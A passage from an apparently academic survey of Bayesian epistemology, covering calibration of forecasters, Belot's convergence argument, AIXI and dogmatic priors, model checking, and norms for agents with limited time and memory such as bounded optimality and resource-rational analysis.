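Without the worm, the patient satisfies this principle. With the worm, a later credence of 0.09 in Illness 1 would mean that the test had come back positive, so her present credence in Illness 1, given that later credence, is two thirds. She therefore violates the principle, and is right to do so. The principle is more plausible as a condition on changes of belief that an agent regards as learning. Skyrms shows that a condition of this form is enough for Good's theorem, even if nobody can say what evidence caused the change.

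Reflection is awkward for an agent that suspects its own prior, because the agent can't expect evidence to move its credence in a particular direction on average. The patient thinks there is a 0.54 chance that her credence in Illness 1 will rise to two thirds and a 0.46 chance that it will fall to 0.09. Weighted by their probabilities, these average about 0.4, which is her credence now. If she thought the evidence would probably show that 0.4 was too high, and didn't think less likely increases would offset the decreases, she would have to lower her credence now.

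### A forecaster's opinion of her own record

A weather forecaster gets far more feedback than a patient. Every day she gives a probability of rain for the next day, and then she sees whether it rains. She is *well calibrated* if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she says 30 per cent, and similarly for every other figure. Calibration looks like a good outside check on her beliefs, since her confidence in them doesn't affect the weather.

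Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster is certain in advance that her forecasts will be well calibrated. Suppose someone tests her rain forecasts on an endless series of days, choosing each day before anyone knows its weather. She gives probability 1 to the claim that the gap between the proportion of rainy days and her average forecast for those days will approach zero. Each forecast is her own estimate of what will happen, given everything so far, so she expects her errors to average zero whatever has gone before, and therefore to cancel out in the long run.

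She remains certain of this even after some very bad records. Suppose that each day she also names a temperature that she thinks the next day has a 50% chance of exceeding. She thinks each outcome is like the toss of a fair coin, independent of all earlier outcomes. She therefore thinks the chance that the temperature will exceed her number on at least 80 of the first 100 days is less than one in a billion. If it does, she must still think it has a 50% chance of exceeding her number on day 101.

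The forecaster's figure for day 101 already reflects all hundred results, and it may be much higher than her earlier figures. But she can't then raise it on the grounds that her figures tend to be too low, because she would have two credences in the same event on the same evidence. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates in this way is incoherent. The argument depends on her learning the outcomes as she goes along. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) point out in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a forecaster without this feedback expects to be calibrated only under further conditions.

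Good calibration takes little skill. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, as is one who correctly alternates between 100 per cent and 0 per cent (Foster and Hart 2023).

### Weather that defeats the forecaster

Some sequences would prove the forecaster wrong, and it is easy to construct one. Suppose she uses Carnap's method with λ = 2, so that after *r* rainy days out of *n*, her forecast is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose also that it rains exactly when her forecast is below one half.

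| Day | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 2 | 1/3 | Rain |
| 3 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 4 | 2/5 | Rain |
| 5 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 6 | 3/7 | Rain |

The weather alternates between dry and rainy days. The forecaster's probabilities of rain get closer to one half, and it rains half the time, so she looks well calibrated when all the days are counted together. But it never rains when she says one half and always rains when she says less. At the outset, she was certain that no pattern like this would continue forever.

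A forecaster whose prior allowed for alternating weather would soon detect the pattern. She would then forecast that rain was very likely on day 20, for example, and under the same rule it would stay dry. Every fixed forecasting method fails on some sequence. Oakes proved this in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), using chances instead of a fixed pattern. In his example, the chance of rain is 0.8 whenever she says 0.3 and 0.3 whenever she says 0.7, so her forecasts stay wrong however long she continues. Dawid had doubted that any coherent prior could be immune to miscalibration but had not ruled it out, and Oakes showed that none is.

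Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but a poker opponent or a rival trader might, and a forecaster can do better against such an opponent by being unpredictable. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature can always find data for which a forecaster who can't randomize does poorly. But a forecaster who can randomize has a method that brings her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the data. In the usual set-up, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe it in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Nature may see everything the forecaster does except the outcome of her randomizing.

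The forecaster doesn't need to randomize much. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a method that chooses at random only between two very close forecasts. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide between 0.49 and 0.51. The weather must be settled before the toss, so rain can no longer be arranged to fall only on the days when she says 0.49. If it rains on half the days, both forecasts are about right. If it rains more often, both are too low and she can move to a higher pair. However, the error shrinks slowly. With the randomized strategies that Gupta and Ramdas discuss, it shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as long.

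This clever result doesn't solve the ideal Bayesian agent's problem. A number that depends on a coin toss is an announcement rather than a credence, so the agent's credences are as vulnerable as before. The method also works for someone who knows nothing about weather, which makes a calibrated record even weaker evidence that a forecaster knows her subject.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Bayesians sometimes have good reason to be confident that they will find the truth. People with λ = 2 and λ = 1,000 disagree widely after seeing 90 red balls in 100 draws, but after 90,000 in 100,000, both would be about 0.90 confident that the next ball will be red. When a fixed set of unknown chances governs a finite number of outcomes, an agent whose prior gives some credence to every range of chances is almost certain to converge on the true ones.

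Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* (an old word for pride), looks at harder problems. In one, someone sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. No finite number of digits can settle this, because any finite string can begin either a periodic or a non-periodic sequence. Belot calls a prior *open-minded* if, whatever digits have appeared so far, some further digits would bring the person's credence in periodicity to at least one half and others would bring it below.

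An adversary who chooses the digits of a binary sequence can keep an open-minded person from ever settling on whether the sequence is periodic. Suppose she gives credence 0.5 to the hypothesis that a fair coin is producing the digits, and divides the rest among periodic sequences, with 0.1 for the sequence of all 1s. After ten 1s, she is more than 99 per cent confident that the sequence is periodic. The adversary then chooses digits that eliminate the periodic sequences she finds most plausible, until her credence that the sequence is periodic falls below one half. Next he follows one of the remaining periodic sequences until her credence rises again, and so on.

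Belot proves that sequences like this are typical in a topological sense, which he explains with a game. Two players take turns extending the sequence by a finite string of any length. A set of sequences is *meagre*, or negligibly small, if the second player has a strategy that keeps the finished sequence out of it no matter what the first player does. On every turn, the second player can add a string that makes the person change her mind twice, so the sequences on which she ends up with a stable, correct answer form a meagre set. Yet her own prior assigns this set probability 1.

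Belot objects that Bayesians aren't allowed to suspect that they might fail. He doesn't blame them for failing, because any other open-minded method fails on typical sequences too. A better prior won't help, because a person who sets aside some credence for the sequences that would have fooled her can then be fooled by others. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), he proves that miscalibration is typical in the same sense, although Bayesian forecasters are certain that they will avoid it.

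Some critics reject the topology. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's conditions are self-defeating, because they require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In a topologically typical sequence, the proportion of 1s never settles, since the second player can always add enough 0s to bring it close to 0 or enough 1s to bring it close to 1. Anyone who based her credences on what is typical in this sense would have to be certain that the proportion wouldn't settle, which is hardly modest. The critics prefer to call rival opinions modest if new facts can resolve the disputes between them. The topology doesn't always favour Belot either, since according to *Pride and Probability*, convergence to the truth is typical for several natural classes of problem, though there are always exceptions among sufficiently complex ones.

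The philosopher Adam Elga replies by giving up one of the laws of probability, *countable additivity*. Under this law, an agent's credence that some claim on an infinite list of incompatible claims is true must equal the sum of its credences in each. The proofs of convergence rely on countable additivity, and without it a coherent agent can have nonzero credence that it will never reach the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the credences Elga and others have offered as modest can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

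The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks Belot has a good argument against exact credences but not against credal sets. Each probability function in a set assigns probability 1 to its own convergence on the truth, but it needn't assign probability 1 to the convergence of the others. This is a better kind of modesty, although the agent still needs a way to act when the functions in its set differ.

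Huttegger (2015) gives the most practical reply in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*. He treats convergence as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. The person watching the digits is certain that she will eventually converge to the truth, but she may have considerable doubt that a million digits will be enough. She can therefore be humble about any amount of data she will actually see. This greatly weakens Belot's charge, but it helps less with Dawid's forecaster, whose problem arose after a hundred days.

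### AIXI and the evidence an agent never sees

The forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she says about it, but an agent that acts determines which evidence it gets through its actions. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced *AIXI*, an ideal agent of this kind. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Roughly, each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight. AIXI conditionalizes on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to rewards in the distant future. No computer could run AIXI, but it is about as close as anyone has come to fully specifying the ideal Bayesian agent.

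A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so the prior depends on the choice of language. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, where changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter enormously for action.

Suppose AIXI can play either of two slot machines. The left one pays 0.1 each time and the right one pays 0.9, but AIXI doesn't know this. Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* adds a special environment to the usual ones. As long as AIXI plays left, it produces exactly the results the ordinary prior would predict. If AIXI ever plays right, it gets 0 forever, which they call hell. Suppose the dogmatic prior gives this environment a credence of 0.99 and leaves 0.01 for the ordinary prior.

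An average reward can't be higher than 1, so playing right is worth at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. AIXI therefore plays left as long as it expects the left machine to pay more than 0.01 on average. The special environment and the ordinary prior predicted the result equally well, so the credence in hell stays at 0.99. The same thing happens on every later play. AIXI learns to predict the left machine perfectly and never finds out that the right machine pays nine times as much.

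Leike and Hutter prove that a dogmatic prior can lock AIXI into any computable policy, as long as the reward AIXI expects from it never gets too low. Such a prior could make AIXI get only a third of its predictions right in a task where random guessing would get half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes other bad priors, including one that makes an agent with a limited horizon indifferent between all its actions.

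Good's theorem gives AIXI no reason to try the right-hand machine, because the theorem applies only when gathering evidence doesn't itself reduce the agent's reward. AIXI expects to lose nearly all its future reward if it tries the machine.

Leike and Hutter would like to rule out the dogmatic prior by insisting on a natural programming language, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Requiring that programs be easy to translate to and from some reference language would not exclude the dogmatic language if its policy is simple. With the figures above, an ordinary program needs only about seven extra binary digits to run in the dogmatic language, and for a simple policy the translation in the other direction is also short. Someone would also still have to choose the reference language.

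Claims that AIXI is optimal depend on the same choice. Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg define an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a prior of this kind. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses its own prior. With a different prior, it can score close to the minimum, and for some priors an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy, because for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

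One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it otherwise would. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as if that environment were real. With the prior above, it would start with an environment from the ordinary prior about one time in a hundred, and some of those environments would lead it to try the right-hand machine. Leike and Hutter describe another agent that explores, BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero in every computable environment.

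However, BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and sometimes it will be right. It may also meet the guarantee by falling into a trap where even the best policy gets almost no reward. Exploration is safe when every mistake is reversible, and there is a broad class of such environments in which a sufficiently patient Bayesian agent learns to act optimally without being made to explore. Outside that class, an agent has only its prior to weigh the danger of never exploring against the danger of making an irreversible mistake.

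### Checking the model from outside

Statisticians often face bad starting assumptions, and they don't rely on conditionalization alone to find them. The λ = 2 forecaster assumes that the chance of rain is the same every day, whatever happened the day before. After 100 days of alternating weather, conditionalizing makes her very confident that this chance is about one half. A statistician would then use the model to simulate many 100-day records and compare them with the real one. The weather typically switches between wet and dry about 50 times in the simulated records, but it switches 99 times in the real one. The statistician would replace the model with one in which each day's weather depends on the previous day's.

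Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that such checks are crucial to good Bayesian work but fall outside Bayesian confirmation theory. A review in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) compares Gelman's approach to Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their theories, and notes that Gelman considers it underdeveloped. Dawid had taken a similar view, that a forecaster should treat her own probabilities as tentatively as she would a piece of medical software and replace them if they kept failing. He admitted that this was incoherent and that the replacement might not do better.

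An orthodox Bayesian can reply that the forecaster's prior was too narrow. Suppose she had given a credence of one in a million to the hypothesis that wet and dry days alternate. After 20 alternating days, this credence would be about 0.66, and after 30 it would be above 0.999. Conditionalizing would have corrected her forecasts without the statistician's help. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane argued that a complete prior already specifies how to respond to every possible record, so a forecaster has no reason to change her prior when one of those records turns up. But he also pointed out that nobody could write such a prior down, since it would have to cover every future discovery that might bear on the weather.

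People can therefore use a wider prior to replace particular checks, but not to replace checking altogether. The simulation is useful because it can reveal a problem before anyone has thought of an alternative. What it reveals depends on what the statistician counts. If she had compared the number of rainy days instead of the number of switches, the model would have passed.

Kadane's objection doesn't apply to AIXI, the ideal agent, because its prior already includes every pattern that a program could produce. But the dogmatic prior includes them all too, and differs from the ordinary one only in its weights. Model checking wouldn't expose it either. If AIXI simulated its future at the left-hand machine, the results would match its records. The evidence that something was wrong would come only from playing the right-hand machine, which AIXI is 99 per cent sure would send it to hell.

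## What does an ideal Bayesian agent tell an agent with limited time and memory?

No person or machine could carry out AIXI's calculations. An agent with limited time and memory might still try to get as close as possible to the ideal Bayesian agent, or it might ask how best to use the time and memory it has. The two approaches can give conflicting advice.

### What real agents can't do

Coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth, however long its proof. Philosophers call an agent that meets this requirement *logically omniscient*. Savage pointed out that the requirement looks odd when someone has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Suppose she will win £10 if she guesses the digit. She hasn't calculated it, so a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possibilities seems sensible. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so the ideal agent has credence 1 in the right digit and 0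 in the others. To match it, she would have to do the calculation, even if that cost her more than £10.

The Dutch book argument is less convincing here than it was against the patient with credence 0.6 in each of two illnesses. That patient could see from her own prices that she would lose money. Someone who pays £1 for a £10 bet on the wrong digit is also certain to lose, but nobody can know the digit is wrong without calculating the correct one. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that coherence should depend on what a person knows. On his view, she must be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it is one, and her credences need to fit only the possibilities she hasn't ruled out.

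On this view, calculation is another source of evidence. If the person guesses now, she can expect £1. If she calculates first, she will get the full £10, so calculating is worthwhile if it costs her less than £9. The drawback of Hacking's standard is that it demands very little of people who never think anything through, because they rule out very few possibilities. (*Logical induction*, a more recent theory, describes how credences in unproved claims should improve over time.)

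The ideal agent also has a complete list of the states that matter. Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who took the first proverb to its limit would have to choose a single plan for her whole life, covering everything that might happen. Savage thought this absurd, and applied his theory to *small worlds*, which are simplified versions of a decision that ignore most distinctions between states. He admitted he had no general rule for choosing them.

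The choice of small world can matter a great deal. The table for the two medicines describes a small world with two states. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a rare Illness 3, for which Medicine 1 has a utility of 3 and Medicine 2 has a utility of −20. If the other 95 per cent is divided between Illnesses 1 and 2 in the same proportions as before, Medicine 1 has an expected utility of 5.28 and Medicine 2 has 4.70. Medicine 2 ranked first in the smaller table, and an agent using only that table could not have foreseen the reversal.

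She may not even know her own credences. Nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence in rain is 0.5239 or 0.5240. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, show how this kind of ignorance can cost a coherent person money. (A state is *luminous* if anyone who is in it can know that they are.) Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She can buy either or both of two bets, each of which costs 25 cents and may pay $1:

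| Bet | Pays $1 if | Her credence that it pays, if her credence in rain is 0.6 | The same, if her credence in rain is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It rains and her credence in rain is 0.4 | **0.3** | 0.2 |
| 2 | It stays dry and her credence in rain is 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.3** |

If her credence in rain is 0.6, she buys only Bet 1, which can't pay because it requires her credence to be 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, she buys only Bet 2, which can't pay either. In both cases, she loses 25 cents whether or not it rains.

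Isaacs and Levinstein recommend *self-confident* decision theories, which calculate expected utility as though the agent were certain of the credences, utilities and options she actually has. Under such a theory, Jane buys the bet she would otherwise have declined. If her credence in rain is 0.6, for example, the theory treats Bet 1 as certain to lose and gives Bet 2 a 0.4 chance of paying $1, which is worth more than 25 cents. She then makes money if it stays dry. She doesn't have to discover what her credence is, since her choices only have to depend on it. Isaacs and Levinstein also imagine a robot, Hal, that will always be unsure of its own credences. Its builder can still program it to respond to them directly, and it will then win bets it would otherwise lose.

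A person who chose like Hal might sometimes be horrified by her own behaviour. She would bet her life on a true description of her own credences for the chance of winning a nickel, even if she thought the description was probably false. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary expected utility theory also bases its advice on credences that the agent may not know. This is a good reply, but it means that Jane can understand expected utility theory perfectly and still be unable to tell whether she is following it. She can also be wrong about her options. A man who injures his back while reaching for a $100 note never had the option of picking it up, even if he thought he did.

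Even someone who had written down all her credences might not be able to use them. A *Bayesian network* stores credences compactly by recording which facts depend directly on which others. For thirty yes-or-no questions, each depending directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough to determine the probability of every combination of answers, of which there are more than a billion. But in 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that calculating a probability from such a network is *NP-hard*. Roughly, this means that a method that was fast for every network could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast general method for those problems, and most experts doubt that one exists.

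A puzzle with many yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions they must satisfy together can be turned into a network that treats each choice as a coin toss. The probability that the tosses satisfy every condition is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so calculating it exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether the puzzle can be solved. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating probabilities in these networks to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. Settling for approximate answers therefore won't always make the calculation feasible. Many networks are easy, though, so these results don't rule out good methods for particular jobs.

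### Getting closer to coherence

An unattainable standard can still be useful. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a metal cylinder. No machinist makes a perfect cylinder, but the specification helps identify which cylinders are better than others. The comparison works only if cylinders closer to the specification also fit the machine better. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel looked for a similar benefit in credences closer to coherence.

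The patient with credence 0.6 in each of two illnesses, exactly one of which she had, was in effect 0.6 confident of a claim and 0.6 confident of its denial. If she paid 0.6 for a bet on each illness, with the winning bet returning 1, she would lose 0.2 for certain. With credences of 0.55, and bets at that price, she would lose only 0.1. Her total squared error would also be lower, whichever illness she had.

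| Credence in claim | Credence in denial | Certain loss | Squared error if claim is true | Squared error if claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.213 | 0.913 |

De Bona and Staffel proved that for any incoherent credences, there is a way of moving towards coherence that brings both benefits. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel concludes more broadly that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. But not every move towards coherence brings both benefits. Someone who went from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.35 would reduce her certain loss to 0.05, but her credences would become much less accurate if the claim was false.

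Even a move in the recommended direction can lead to worse choices. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. If he moves straight towards them, his certain loss shrinks and his squared error falls however the coin lands. Now he has to choose between two options:

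| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility, using the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | **4.6** |

If he relies on his credence in heads, he chooses G as long as it is below 1/3, so raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 makes him switch to F, the worse option. If he relies on his credence in tails, he chooses G only when it is above 2/3, so moving it to 0.5 is not enough. He would do better to keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

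Konek concludes that the size of someone's certain loss is a poor measure of how well their credences guide action, since a conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster can both be perfectly coherent. He prefers to measure guidance with scoring rules based on how well credences do across many possible bets. If the measures of guidance and accuracy are similar enough, some way of approaching coherence is guaranteed to improve both. This repairs the argument that coherence is worth approaching, but Joshua would still be wrong to move toward the nearest coherent credences when he knows the chances. Staffel says her theory is meant for evaluating credences, not for advising people how to change them.

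How incoherent someone is can also depend on luck. The philosopher Boris Babic shows that an incoherent agent may become more or less coherent when it updates, depending on the evidence. Suppose the patient with the blood test has a credence of 0.43 in a negative result when it should be 0.46, and all her other credences are right. If the test is positive, she divides by the correct 0.54, and her credences in the two illnesses are two thirds and one third, which is coherent. If it is negative, she divides by 0.43 and gets 0.09 and 0.98, which add up to about 1.07. Before the test, her error would have cost her 0.03 on a bet of 1. Now it costs her either nothing or 0.07, although her reasoning is equally good in both cases.

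### When copying the ideal makes things worse

In 1986, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a simpler way for imitation to go wrong. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate, the leading expert on a subject, to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and then write the review. But he knows that if he accepts, he will never get around to writing it, whereas if he declines, someone less expert will write an adequate review. An ideal reviewer would accept. Jackson and Pargetter think that Procrastinate should decline, because accepting is only good as part of a plan that he won't carry out.

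Some philosophers disagree, because nothing prevents him from writing the review once he has accepted. Letting him off would seem to treat his laziness as an excuse. This objection is much weaker when the obstacle is a limit on memory or computing speed. A chess player who copies a grandmaster's queen sacrifice but can't calculate the moves that justify it will probably just lose the queen.

Limited agents also need habits that would be pointless for the ideal one. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, uses the example of dividing a restaurant bill. People should sometimes check their result, though an agent that never makes mistakes would waste time by doing so. Checking isn't a weaker version of anything the ideal agent does. *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (Staffel 2017) also finds that a limited agent forming new credences doesn't always get the best results by following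 the ideal rules.

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem about this, the *general theory of the second best*. If something prevents an agent from meeting one of the conditions for the best outcome, it may do better by abandoning some of the other conditions too. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, illustrates this with someone who has *a* apples, *b* bananas and *c* cherries, in amounts that needn't be whole numbers. Her welfare is *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, so each fruit is worth more to her when she has more of the others. Her supplies are limited by the equation *a* + *b*²*c*² + (*b*² + *c*²)/4 = 1. She does best with 0.577 apples and 0.668 each of bananas and cherries, for a welfare of about 1.218.

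Daoust then adds a restriction that forces one of the ratios in the solution to be twice its ideal value. Keeping bananas and cherries equal, as in the ideal, would then give a welfare of about 1.097, but having about 1.5 times as many cherries as bananas would give 1.108. Keeping the part of the ideal that is still achievable therefore reduces welfare.

The theorem applies only if the quantities affect one another. If each fruit contributed to her welfare separately and had its own budget, a problem with the apples would be no reason to change how many bananas she buys. Daoust also warns that "approximating the ideal" has several meanings. It might mean copying as many features of the ideal as possible, which is a bad policy in some cases. Someone whose perfect party would have 100 guests and 100 pieces of cake shouldn't bake 100 pieces if nobody is coming. The theorem is about the more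 sensible policy of preserving the relationships between quantities, such as one piece of cake per guest. Professor Procrastinate would be copying a feature, so the theorem doesn't apply to his case. Daoust argues that the theorem does apply to some problems in Bayesian epistemology, but that philosophers have often cited it for cases that don't fit it.

A better method can also be less coherent. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers someone choosing between cars. She could always buy the cheapest, and compare safety ratings only if two prices are identical. Her choices would be consistent, but she would refuse to pay even a dollar more for a much safer car. It seems better to ignore price differences below $1,000 and choose the safer car in those cases, even though this rule can make her choices inconsistent.

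| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

With the improved method, she chooses A over B and B over C, because the prices in each pair are close and the safety ratings differ by more than a star. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so she chooses C over A. Her preferences form a cycle, which violates expected utility theory.

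She could avoid the circle by putting a price on safety. If she valued each star at $500, she would always rank A first, C second and B third. With only two features to compare, this takes little effort, so the example doesn't prove that she has to be incoherent to choose well. Thorstad's argument is stronger for people who face many kinds of decision. They do better with several shortcuts than with one, because no single shortcut works well everywhere. But the more shortcuts they have, the more likely they are to judge similar cases differently.

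### The best program for a given machine

Perhaps we shouldn't measure a limited agent's distance from the ideal at all. We could instead compare it with everything else that an agent with the same limits could do. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed this idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is *bounded optimal* for a machine if no other program that the machine can run would do better in the environment where it has to work. In symbols, the best program is

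*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*, *U*), where *l* ranges over *L*(*M*).

*M* is the machine and *L*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run. Agent(*l*, *M*) is the behaviour of program *l* running on *M*, including any delays. *V* is the expected utility of that behaviour in the environment *E*, according to the utility function *U*. "Argmax" means the program with the highest *V*.

A hypothetical device in an ambulance has to choose a treatment for each patient. It can run a program called Exact, which analyses all of the patient's symptoms in 15 seconds, or one called Quick, which uses only a blood test and takes 2 seconds. Patients' average utility is 8 with the treatment Exact selects, 7 with the one Quick selects, and 3 with no treatment. The device has 10 seconds to act for 70 per cent of patients and 20 seconds for the rest. A combined program runs Quick, stores the answer,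 then runs Exact. It uses Exact's answer if that is ready in time, and Quick's otherwise.

| Program | Average utility with 10 seconds | Average utility with 20 seconds | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Quick | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Quick, then Exact | 7 | 8 | **7.3** |

The best program depends on the machine as well as the task. On this machine, the combined program is best and Exact, which imitates the ideal agent most closely, is worst. If the machine didn't have enough memory for both programs, Quick would be best. If it ran twice as fast, Exact would finish in 7.5 seconds, and both it and the combined program would average 8.

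Unlike coherence, this standard can always be met fully by some agent with the given machine. A finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be as good as any other. But the standard applies to programs, not single choices. If the device has room only for Quick, it will use Quick even for a patient who could have waited for a better answer. It may make a choice that looks poor by itself because that choice belongs to the best available policy, as a one-boxer does in leaving $1,000 behind.

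The designer, not the device, found the best program. She took as long as she needed and used information about patients and deadlines that the device may not have. An agent can therefore be bounded optimal without having any way to find out that it is. Checking might even make the device perform worse, since its 10 seconds per patient are barely enough to choose a treatment.

The designer's calculation is only as accurate as her beliefs. Suppose the device can hold just one program, and she wrongly thinks that 90 per cent of patients can wait 20 seconds. She will expect an average of 7.5 from Exact and 7 from Quick, so she will install Exact, whose real average will be 4.5.

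The designer of such a program has limits too. A memory of 1,000 bits can hold any one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different programs, far too many to test one by one. Russell and Subramanian therefore study types of program whose structure is simple enough for a designer to find the best version efficiently. They also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program on the original machine in every sufficiently complex environment. A designer can then aim for a program that is good up to a constant factor in speed.

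### Human shortcuts

People have no designer who worked out the best program for their brains, but evolution and learning may have had a similar effect. In 2020, the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a research method called *resource-rational analysis*, which starts from the assumption that people make good use of limited mental resources. A researcher specifies the problem that the mind has to solve, the mental operations available and what they cost. She then looks for the method with the highest value of

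(expected utility of the result) − (expected cost of the thinking).

If people don't behave as this method predicts, she revises her assumptions about the mind's limits and tries again.

This can explain some apparent errors. When people estimate an unfamiliar number, they often start from a figure they have just seen and don't adjust it enough, a bias called *anchoring*. Suppose someone's starting figure is 16 units too high, each round of thought halves the error, and the effort of each round is as bad as 1.5 units of error.

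| Rounds of thought | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | **6.5** |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 7.0 |

She does best by stopping after three rounds, when her estimate is still 2 units too high. Her answers will be biased towards her starting figure, but removing the bias would take more additional rounds than the gain in accuracy justifies.

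Critics worry that this kind of explanation is too easy to find. If the penalty for each round of thinking in the example were 0.6 units, stopping after four rounds would be best, and other penalties would justify stopping elsewhere. A researcher who can choose the penalty after seeing the behaviour can make almost any amount of bias look rational. The explanation is much more convincing if she measures the penalty separately, or if she can also use it to predict how people's answers change when they are in a hurry.

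Some errors may not come from limited resources. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues replied to Lieder and Griffiths that people sometimes update in the wrong direction. For example, when people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, even though they expected it to be lighter. A shortage of time or memory might explain why someone responds too little to evidence, but it less easily explains why they would respond in the wrong direction.

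It is also hard to explain how a mind could acquire such well-adapted methods. The cognitive scientist Maria Otworowska and colleagues proved in 2018 that finding a set of shortcuts that suits an environment well is intractable in general. An explanation that avoids intractable calculations in everyday thinking may therefore require equally intractable ones from evolution or learning. Lieder and Griffiths don't need people's methods to be perfect, and evolution has had a long time to search. But the claim that people's shortcuts are fairly good makes less precise predictions than the claim that they are the best available.

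### Do ideal norms apply to limited agents?

The best program for a limited agent can look very different from the ideal, but ideal norms may still apply to such an agent. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr says she thinks that they apply to everyone and that people simply fail to meet them. A common objection is that "ought" implies "can", so it makes no sense to tell people that they ought to be logically omniscient if they can't be. But some people have a delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to somebody else, and no proof will change their minds. In a sense they can't believe the truth, yet their belief still seems clearly irrational.

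Carr explains the disagreement by noting that "ought" depends on what we hold fixed. Kerry ought to return her library books by 6 p.m. But given that it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These statements don't conflict, because both rely on the library's rules and only the second holds her location fixed. Similarly, Carr thinks that ideal and ordinary judgments of rationality rank beliefs in the same way, but that ordinary judgments hold some human limits fixed.

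Carr argues that only the ideal judgments are *normatively robust*, meaning that they don't depend on social conventions or an arbitrary choice of context. For example, we could excuse someone for missing a contradiction only if finding it would have taken her more than a minute, or an hour, or a year. Different cutoffs suit different purposes, and Carr sees no uniquely correct one.

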